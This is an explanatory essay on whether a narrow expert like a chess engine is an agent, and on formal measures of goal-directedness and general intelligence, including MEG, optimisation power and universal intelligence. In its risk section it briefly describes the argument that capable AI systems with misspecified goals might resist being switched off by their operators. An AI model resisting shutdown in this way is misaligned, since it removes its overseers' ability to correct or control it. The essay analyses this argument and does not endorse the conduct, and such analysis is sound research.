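# Whether narrow competence counts as general agency, and how goal pursuit across domains is measured

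## Agents, goals and domains: what the question asks

In artificial intelligence and much of philosophy, an agent is a system whose behaviour is directed at a goal. Researchers disagree about what else the word requires. They disagree, for example, about whether a system that pursues one goal with great skill in one setting, and can do nothing outside it, is an agent, and if so, whether it is in any sense a general one. Chess programs are the usual example. Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997 and its successors are stronger still, but these programs can only play chess.

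Three examples show how widely the cases vary. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off. A chess engine analyzes a position and chooses a move. A person plays chess in the evening, but she also cooks, pays the bills, gets a child to school and finds a plumber when the boiler fails.

The thermostat, the chess engine and the person each follow a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action given what the system has observed. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) represents a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. The *environment* is whatever receives a system's actions and returns observations. The thermostat's environment is the heated room, and the engine's is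 the board, the rules and the opponent. The person's includes the house, the family, the shops, the bank and a chessboard. A *domain* is a family of environments that share rules, inputs and actions, such as chess against any opponent, or web browsing.

A *goal* is the outcome that the behaviour aims at, and a *utility function* gives each outcome a number that states how well it meets the goal. Chess has an unusually simple utility function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The thermostat's utility function could be minus the gap in degrees between the room and the target. Nobody has a formula for the person, who weighs a clean kitchen against an hour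 of chess differently depending on how tired she is.

### Two questions in one

"Is a chess engine a general agent?" combines the question of whether the engine is an agent at all with the question of what range of goals or environments its agency covers.

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) takes from earlier literature the idea that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. The thesis formally defines entities, actions and perceptions but leaves goal pursuit undefined. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) treat a system as having agency if a boundary separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

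A working thermostat arguably counts as an agent, but each part of that verdict depends on a choice the observer made beforehand. The observer must decide whether the system includes only the sensor and the switch or the heater as well. Deciding what counts as a goal is harder. Abel and colleagues point out that one can credit even a broken thermostat, stuck on an output of 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a further principle, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's requirement that talk of goals must help to predict the system. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame", their name for the whole set of prior decisions. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a frame to later work. Frames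 can still differ in usefulness, and one on which rocks have goals adds nothing to what gravity already explains.

None of the four conditions concerns range, whichever frame is used. If the thermostat meets them, it does so with one room and one target temperature, and if the engine meets them, it does so by playing only chess. Showing that a system is an agent therefore doesn't show how many domains it can act in. The definition allows for a *narrow agent*, a system that pursues a goal competently in one domain only. Anyone who finds the phrase contradictory has to add a condition about breadth and defend it.

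### Many goals, or many environments

In the literature, *generality* means either the range of goals a system can pursue or the range of environments it can pursue them in. A system can have a wide range of one and a very narrow range of the other.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "general" for competence at many goals inside a single environment. Their environment is a finite set of states, with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another after each action. The simplest goals are to reach some state eventually, or to reach it at the very next step. Longer goals chain these into sequences, and an "or" can join several sequences. In one of their examples a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine, step by step, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The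 agent must then satisfy, for every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it),

where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best policy would. Researchers call the shortfall from the best possible performance *regret*, and the inequality puts a ceiling on it. It does not require the agent to cope with a second environment.

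*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", so the breadth it requires is in environments rather than tasks. An intelligent agent need not be the best in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn. Some of the informal definitions listed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) refer to a broad range of tasks, and others to a wide range of environments. Zhu's notation separates the two, with e for the environment and g for the task. Kitchens, offices and warehouses are different values of e, while navigating a room and handling an object are different values of g. Zhu defines a generalist agent as a single policy that earns high expected reward across both environments and tasks.

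AlphaZero is not very general in either sense. Its policy takes no goal as an input, so nobody can make a trained chess system pursue a different goal, such as losing as fast as possible or moving its king to the far side of the board, without changing the scoring and retraining it. A thermostat with a dial accepts about twenty goals, one for each setting, and the same model works in any number of rooms. Simply counting goals and environments would therefore make the thermostat more general than the chess system in both senses. That result is implausible, so the count needs a criterion for which goals and environments are different enough to count separately.

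### Where a domain ends

Even chess, whose rules fit on a page, has no natural boundary as a domain. It is one game by its rules, but an enormous number of problems if each position is treated as a new one. *Sequencing Chess* (2016) gives 10^42 legal positions as a reasonable estimate, give or take seven orders of magnitude. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, or Japanese chess. A strong engine plays well in positions that have never occurred before, so someone who counts each position as an environment can truthfully say that the engine succeeds in more environments than a person could visit in a lifetime.

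It is just as unclear where one domain ends and another begins. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) created nine variants of chess by making small changes to the rules, keeping the board, the pieces and the starting arrangement the same. In one variant nobody may castle, in another pawns can step sideways, and in a third a player who forces stalemate wins. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on each variant. It is hard to say whether standard chess and the nine variants are ten domains or one. Chess itself has changed more than this over the centuries, since the medieval queen and bishop were much weaker than today's.

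One way to define a domain is to say that it ends where a system's competence drops. Experiments with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start, suggest that this boundary may depend on the choice of opponent. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a neural network that had learned ordinary chess was tested against other programs. It reached 2054 on the Elo scale of playing strength at ordinary chess but only 1539 at Chess960, which by this definition lies outside its domain. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to imitate the moves of the leading engine, Stockfish. On the public server Lichess, their network rated 1550 at ordinary chess and 1571 at Chess960. In a six-player tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it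 came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. They suspect that the opponents account for the difference, because Stockfish searches for the best move in either game, while human players rely on memorised openings and so also play worse when the pieces are shuffled.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. The network still chose a legal move about 96 per cent of the time, but its rating fell to 1178 and it came last in the tournament. A single network can therefore keep following the rules in unfamiliar games where it no longer plays well. Stockfish cannot play Horde because its objective is checkmate and White has no king, so the researchers had to use a modified engine.

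Some domains are still clearly distinct. The person's kitchen and her chessboard have no rules, inputs or actions in common, and no sensible scheme would merge them. Similar environments are harder to count, so "competent in fifty environments" means very little unless whoever claims it explains how they counted.

### The learning algorithm and the trained network

The name AlphaZero refers to both a learning algorithm and the players it produces, and whether AlphaZero counts as general depends on which of the two is being assessed.

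Silver and colleagues applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go. They kept the network design and all the settings the same except the random noise that makes the program explore, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake the version of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo that had beaten the professional Lee Sedol. In matches of a hundred games, the fully trained players lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. This is good evidence that the algorithm is general over board games of roughly this type.

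But the researchers trained a separate instance for each game. According to Plaat, the instances differ in both their inputs and their weights. Each network receives the board as a stack of grids that people designed by hand for its game, with 17 grids for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold the network's skill. A network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Combining all three networks with a selector switch would produce a system that plays three games but cannot play a fourth.

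The boundary condition of Abel and colleagues matters here because the answer depends on what is counted as the agent. If the agent is only the finished player, all the learning happened before it existed, and its competence is narrow. The whole training process, counted as one agent, does adapt to new games, provided that someone supplies the rules, designs the input grids and pays for the hardware (the original experiment used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games). The issue hardly arises with people, because the same person learns chess and cooking and keeps both skills. For a machine that has stopped learning, the trained policy is usually the better thing to judge, because it chooses the actions.

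### What depends on the answer

The question matters for assessing the risks of AI. According to one common argument, which *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* calls the Misspecified Goal argument, very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and will work against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. The argument requires that a system keep pursuing its goals beyond the task it was trained on. For example, the worry that a system would prevent its operators from switching it off is a prediction about a novel situation. A chess engine doesn't support that worry, however strong it becomes, because it can only make chess moves. Eric Drexler has suggested that superintelligence might consist of many narrow, task-specific systems, a model that *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews. In that case, the Misspecified Goal argument would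 be much weaker, though narrow systems could still do harm in other ways.

Four views of what agency requires lead to different conclusions about the chess engine. On the first, the engine is an agent because people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it aims to win. The second requires competence in more than one environment, so the engine does not qualify, however well it plays chess. On the third, the answer depends on the engine's internal workings, specifically whether it plans and whether it contains a world model, which is information that can be used to predict the results of its actions. The fourth treats agency and generality as separate properties that can occur in any combination, so the engine may be strongly agentic but hardly general.

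## The view that a narrow expert is an agent because goals predict its behaviour

On the first view, a chess engine is an agent because assuming that it is trying to win helps its opponents predict its play. Its inability to cook or play Go doesn't count against its agency, because a goal can predict a system's behaviour very well within a single domain.

### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that a person playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would use the laws of nature and the state of the hardware to trace the effects of her move through the machine until it printed a reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it in practice. From the design stance, she would follow the program's instructions step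 by step, assuming that the machine had no fault. Dennett thought the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

The player can still take the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. She considers the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules that limit it and the information it has about the position. She then works out the most reasonable move and expects the computer to make it.

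Such predictions can easily go wrong, because she may misjudge what information the computer has, the position may have no single best move, or she may be too weak a player to find it. Dennett calls them precarious but points out that they come true often enough to be useful when no other method is manageable. The choice of stance is practical, so a repairman, for example, will sensibly choose the physical stance. An opponent can also refuse to take the intentional stance towards the computer, if she accepts that it will beat her.

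Dennett thinks doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires are misplaced, because someone who prefers to talk of stored information and goal specifications will make the same predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) goes further and argues that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously".

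Most chess positions allow many legal moves, but only about half a dozen are reasonable, and an observer can identify these by assuming that the player wants to win. The strategy is even more reliable for less detailed predictions. In Dennett's example, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact orders, but an observer may be quite sure that he won't buy utilities today. Similarly, a club player can't predict a modern chess engine's moves, but she can safely predict that it will beat her without knowing anything about its code.

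Dennett holds that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it then predicts behaviour is a matter of fact. He defends this against the objection that goals are only a convenience for observers who can't predict behaviour from physics. In a version from the philosopher Robert Nozick, Martians are so intelligent that they can predict everything people do from the motion of particles, and so have no use for beliefs and desires. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors without noticing that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

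The same reply applies to chess engines. Two engines with entirely different code will both avoid taking a knight if doing so would lose them a rook. An observer who knew only their circuits would not see what they had in common.

Dennett's definition also has to exclude something. He imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put always comes true, but the lectern doesn't qualify, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. A chess engine is different, because assuming it wants to win gives an opponent predictions she didn't already have.

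### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. An observer uses a system's inputs and outputs to compute the probability that the system is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than a *device*, which responds to its inputs by a rule.

The observer begins with the devices. Each candidate device d is a rule that gives a probability for every possible output, given the history so far. Since the observer doesn't know which rule is the right one, she combines all of them in a weighted average, or mixture:

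M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ_d w_d × d(outputs | inputs),

where w_d is the weight that she gives to rule d in advance.

The agents need a second mixture. For each candidate utility function u, the observer works out the best action at every step. She assumes that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a random mistake with probability ε. She doesn't know the error rate either, so she averages over all values of ε between 0 and 1, which gives a single policy π_u for each goal. She then averages over the goals:

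M_g(outputs | inputs) = Σ_u w_u × π_u(outputs | inputs).

Before watching the system, she considers "agent" and "device" equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The result depends on which mixture gave the higher probability to what the system actually did.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device chooses its next move based on the kind of cell in front of it (six possibilities) and its own last move (four). That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are about 10^14 possible rules. The researchers also allowed for errors in following them. An agent has one of only four possible goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

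The table shows each path's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a mixture gave it. Lower is better, and a mixture that scores 1 lower than another gave the path about 2.7 times as much probability as the other did.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
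| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Changing from one balloon to another midway | 64.49 | 30.30 if the observer allows for switching, 92.14 if not |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the agent mixture leads by 6.85, which makes the odds that the triangle is an agent more than 900 to 1. For the circles, the odds that it is a device are more than 200 million to 1. Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall. A simple rule predicted its path far better than any of the four goals did, although the triangle may look as if it wants to avoid walls.

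The agent mixture's lead is larger on the roundabout path (11.49) than on the direct one. This is possible because a longer path supplies more evidence. The probability therefore measures confidence that the system is an agent, which can be higher for a clumsy agent than for an efficient one.

The result for the triangle that switches goals depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. If she assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the path looks like very poor pursuit of any balloon, and the device mixture is well ahead. If she allows for occasional switches, the agent mixture leads by 34. The calculation also gives the probability that each balloon is the goal at every step, and on this path the probability settled on the green one only after the triangle had entered the middle corridor.

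Neither mixture predicts the random path well. Giving each direction a probability of one quarter at every step would score 138.6, better than both. The calculation still gives "device" a probability of 0.92 because it allows only two answers.

These results depend on an uneven comparison. The agent mixture uses a map of the whole grid, while the device rules use only the cell ahead. But the short list of goals doesn't include avoiding walls or running in circles. An observer with a longer list of goals or more complex device rules could get different odds from the same paths.

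Orseau and colleagues also discuss a real narrow expert, the policy network in AlphaGo. This network goes directly from a position to a move, and it plays Go at a high level even without the program's search through possible continuations. It is purely reactive, like a thermostat. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while its goal, to win at Go, takes only a few words to state. They conclude that a system can be a strong candidate for the intentional stance even if it does no planning.

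The comparison is complicated because a goal predicts nothing until someone has worked out which moves serve it, and in Go that takes an enormous amount of calculation. In the most idealised version of the theory, the devices include every possible computer program, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. One of these programs is a general-purpose planner with the goal of winning at Go written into it. It makes the same predictions as the agent description, and its only disadvantage is the planner's length, so the agent description's lead has a fixed limit however long the observer watches.

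An observer could also penalise programs for their running time. This penalty would count the imitation planner's planning but not the agent description's, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They did not run the calculation on AlphaGo's network, so their remark about it is a plausible but informal argument.

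### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same idea in Dennett but measures how goal-directed a system is. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function than by guessing at random.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility function is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

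Calculating MEG requires knowing how a cheese-seeker would behave. A perfect one would never go the wrong way, so a single mistake would rule out the hypothesis that the mouse seeks cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible (entropy measures randomness). These policies range from always going the wrong way, through tossing a coin, to always going the right way.

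The next step is to find the policy on this list that best predicts the mouse, which is the one that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing would score ln ½ ≈ −0.69. MEG is the difference between the two, 0.19 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

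For a policy π with several decisions, the definition is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1 / |D|) ) ].

Here π* ranges over the maximally random policies for the utility function U, D is a decision with |D| options, and E_π is the average over the situations and choices that π produces.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. Some guarantee like this is needed because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Under the older method they adapted, a mouse that always got the cheese would look more goal-directed if the observer scored the outcomes +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1. They also prove that MEG is zero whenever the system's decisions can't affect the outcome, so a mouse can't be goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather.

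The maximum is the sum of ln |D| over all decisions, and a system reaches it if its policy is the only optimal one. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each. Dennett's lectern has only one option, to stay where it is, so its maximum is ln 1 = 0.

Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they left the measure unsigned for simplicity.

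If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can search a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the system must get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff between them. Wind sometimes blows it one square closer to the cliff than its move would take it. It receives a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

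One experiment varied how often the policy departed from the best move. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the score for the known reward was 2.4, and it fell almost to zero as errors became more frequent. The score for the best-fitting unknown goal fell from 26.1 to about 0.1. Another experiment used optimal policies but enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the known reward was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the goal becoming easier, since more policies then do well by chance and success is weaker evidence of pursuit. The score for an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36 because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and reaching just those squares is still difficult.

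The score drops surprisingly steeply, from 37.8 for a perfect policy to 2.4 for one with a 10 per cent error rate. This is probably because a few falls from the cliff lower the average reward to a level that fairly random policies also reach, so the known reward predicts little of the policy's behaviour. An expert that makes rare but serious mistakes could therefore get a low score for the goal its designers intended.

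MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG can't be calculated from a record of past behaviour alone, because it requires running different policies in the environment, and that the calculation may be infeasible in large environments. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal very little. If the observer overlooks the outcome that the system is really steering towards, the score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides for goal-directedness.

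### What a narrow expert scores

Suppose a chess engine has 30 legal moves at each turn and makes 40 moves in a game. The highest possible MEG is then 40 × ln 30, or about 136 nats, roughly 200 times the maximum for the mouse. The engine would reach this maximum if every position had a single best move and it always played that move. In real chess several moves are often equally good, so even a perfect player would score somewhat less. Nobody could compute a perfect player's exact score, since that would require the value of every position in chess, but a strong engine should come fairly close to it.

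The calculation uses only the environment that the observer supplies, in this case chess. The engine can't play Go, but its chess score would be the same if it could. Orseau and colleagues' probability likewise depends only on the observed path and the candidate descriptions used to explain it. By either measure, a system that does one thing very well can score as highly as one that also does many other things.

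Supporters of the first view can accept this implication, but it limits what anyone may conclude from a high score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG applies only to the situations in which the observer measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. A utility function can predict behaviour well in one setting only because it correlates with the system's real goal there. The view is also open to the objection that such goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. A low score doesn't show that a system isn't pursuing a goal, because unskilled pursuit also scores low. Other measures therefore assess goal-directedness relative to capability.

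The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a related objection in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay about Dennett. Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but doubts that it can support arguments about AI risk, which depend on behaviour in novel situations. If "agent" only means that goals have predicted the system's behaviour so far, that doesn't explain why they should keep predicting it in a new setting. jbkjr replied that one could require an intentional description that also holds in new situations. To find one, an observer would need further assumptions about how the system works inside and how it learned, and Shah agreed.

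Both sides of this exchange can be right about a chess engine. The assumption that it wants to win holds in new positions as well as in past games, but predicts nothing outside chess.

### Thermostats

By this standard a thermostat is an agent too, and Dennett doesn't avoid the conclusion. In *True Believers* he describes a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it comes to believe the room is warm enough. He likewise describes a clam that keeps its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. To anyone who thinks agency is special, this looks like a refutation of the standard.

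MEG strengthens the objection. Suppose a thermostat takes a reading every minute, and each time one of its two settings, on or off, is clearly better. If it always chooses correctly, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per reading, as much as the perfect mouse. After 200 readings, which take three hours and 20 minutes, it has scored about 139 nats, slightly more than the highest possible score for the chess game above. If MEG measured how much of an agent something is, the thermostat would then count as more of an agent than the chess engine.

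MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, so the best answer is that it doesn't measure agency. A few hours of correct switching is strong evidence that a thermostat isn't switching at random. Comparing scores across problems of different sizes makes little sense without some adjustment, such as dividing each score by its maximum, but that adjustment would give the thermostat a perfect score.

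Orseau and colleagues' method handles thermostats better because it compares the goal with a mechanical rule instead of with random behaviour. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so the thermostat stays near the borderline between device and agent. For AlphaGo's network, the mechanical description is far longer than the goal. This gives the first view a principled way to rank the Go program above the thermostat, provided that one accepts how the method accounts for the computation needed for planning.

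In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests another way to draw the distinction. He describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiologist would probably find nothing common to these behaviours that sets them apart from the animal's other behaviour. Only the goal of getting food unites them. A thermostat pursues its goal in one way, which a mechanical rule fully describes. A chess engine can win in many ways, such as by direct attack or a slow endgame, so within chess it is more like the animal. Its designers might reply that the search procedure unites these games just as well as the goal does. That reply wouldn't work for AlphaGo's policy network, which plays without searching.

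Dennett replies to the objection by saying that the differences are of degree, though of very great degree. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI and recommends that people ask a question of degree instead of debating whether future systems will "be agents". A graded answer can be informative if it is clear what the degrees measure. Orseau and colleagues measure an observer's confidence, and MacDermott and colleagues measure an amount of evidence. Neither is quite what people mean when they say that a person is more of an agent than a thermostat.

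Dennett comes closer to that meaning with a thought experiment in which he gradually improves a thermostat. The simplest version has so little contact with the world that its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Dennett then gives it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear to hear them say how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. He also lets it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, it becomes harder to find another job the system could do without internal changes, and more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and a particular room. There is no single point at which it changes from a mere mechanism into a believer.

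A chess engine is hard to place on this scale. It is far more complicated inside than any thermostat, and hardly anything except chess would fit its internal states. But its contact with the world is almost as limited, since it only takes in a position and gives out a move. If the pieces stood for armies in a real war fought by the rules of chess, the engine would play exactly the same way. Dennett had noticed something like this by 1971, when he called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any person or animal, it does nothing but play chess. He didn't take this as a reason to deny that it was an intentional system. Still, the improved thermostat gains its richer beliefs by perceiving and doing more kinds of things, so even on Dennett's account a system's range affects how much of a believer it is.

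## The view that breadth across environments is what counts

On the second view, a chess engine isn't an agent, because it can pursue its goal in only one kind of environment. The formal versions of this view mostly come from people who were trying to define intelligence, so applying them to agency requires a further argument. But unlike the two measures in the previous section, they score a system higher if it can pursue goals in more kinds of environment.

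### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Of these terms, he gives only "optimization" an exact definition. He assumes that the observer can rank the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and can count them. The system's power, in bits, is then

log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

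If a puzzle can end in eight ways, a system that reaches the best ending exerts log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one that reaches the second best exerts log₂ (8/2) = 2 bits. If only one random attempt in a million would do as well as the system, it exerts about 20 bits.

A chess engine that finds the single best move among 32 exerts 5 bits of optimisation power, or 200 bits if it does this 40 times in a game. Optimisation power, like MEG, can therefore be very high for a system that does only one thing.

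The score also depends on what the observer compares the system with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, makes this explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Suppose random moves would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, while a club player would beat the same opponent half the time. A win then scores about 20 bits compared with random play, but only one bit compared with the club player.

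Another difficulty is that a rare outcome may be easy to reach. Commenting on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Toby compared two tasks that both require a string of ten million binary digits. The first requires all the digits to be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can achieve it. The second requires the string to be a music file that sounds nice. This scores fewer bits because many more strings qualify, but it is much harder.

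Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only to someone who has already seen the pattern. A system that tried random strings and learned only whether each had passed would find the first task harder. Another commenter answered that this changes if the system gets a graded score after each attempt, because it can then improve its string step by step. Both are right, so the number of bits doesn't show how much skill a result required unless the observer also knows how the system searched.

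### Why "efficient" and "cross-domain"

Yudkowsky includes efficiency because a system with enough resources can achieve unlikely results without much intelligence. His main example is natural selection, which has had 3.85 billion years and about 10^44 experiments. He argues that human engineers with the same opportunities would produce far better designs than biology has. He therefore proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

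The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky largely agrees. He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second mind is probably better designed. He concedes that his division is "handwaving" and that he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs of systems would then have no ranking.

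The requirement that optimisation be cross-domain is meant to exclude systems like Deep Blue. Yudkowsky compares it to a bee, which builds hives but can't build dams, and to a beaver, which builds dams but can't build hives. People can learn to build both. He also notes that Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat at chess, could easily have switched the machine off if he had been free to use any means. Turning off a switch takes one bit of optimisation, since a switch has two positions. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of moves a second, but it couldn't have protected itself because it could only choose chess moves.

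Commenters complained that the formula, which divides power by resources, doesn't account for breadth. It gives the same result whether a system exerted its power in one domain or in fifty. Toby asked which domains Yudkowsky had in mind, since no system can do well in all possible ones. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, David suggested defining power over a whole class of problems. For example, a program that always moves uphill will find the top of a single hill but get stuck on a minor peak in a mountain range. Only a test on many landscapes would distinguish it from a better program. Another commenter replied that such a definition could give more weight to simpler problems. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a measure of that kind the year before.

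### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that policy π collects in μ. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward. For example, chess with a reward for winning is a different environment from chess with a reward for losing.

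K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has very high complexity because it has no pattern that a short program could use.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Some unequal weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A system that follows this principle will, on average, do well under these weights. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. For example, an intricate world that gives the full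 reward whatever the system does is complex but easy.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. They argue that the learner scores higher than Deep Blue, because almost every environment has some pattern it can use, while Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns outside chess. They consider this the right result for a measure of general intelligence. They are less sure how people would compare, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning algorithms might score higher than we do.

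A small example shows how the weights work. Suppose that there are only three environments: pressing two buttons alternately, with a complexity of 2 bits; chess, with 5; and running a household, with 8. Their weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/256. (Real complexities would be much greater.)

| System | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect at the buttons, useless elsewhere | 1/4 | 0.250 |
| Half marks in all three | ½ × (1/4 + 1/32 + 1/256) | 0.143 |
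| Half marks at the buttons, useless elsewhere | ½ × 1/4 | 0.125 |
| Perfect at chess and running a household, useless at the buttons | 1/32 + 1/256 | 0.035 |
| Perfect at chess, useless elsewhere | 1/32 | 0.031 |

The system with half marks in all three environments scores more than four times as much as the perfect chess player, which fits the second view. But it scores less than the button specialist, which is just as narrow as the chess player. A specialist's rank therefore depends on how simple its domain is. The buttons account for 88 per cent of the broad system's score. Even a system that pressed them at random would alternate about half the time, get about half marks there, and so outscore an expert in both chess and housekeeping.

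With realistic complexities, the differences would be far more extreme. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add only about 10^(−301) to a system's score. Υ therefore measures competence in simple environments more than breadth. Legg and Hutter could reply that anything able to run a household would also work out how to alternate two buttons, so the strangest comparisons in the table would rarely arise. The reply is reasonable for people and other flexible learners, but chess engines are excellent in a complex environment and useless in simple ones.

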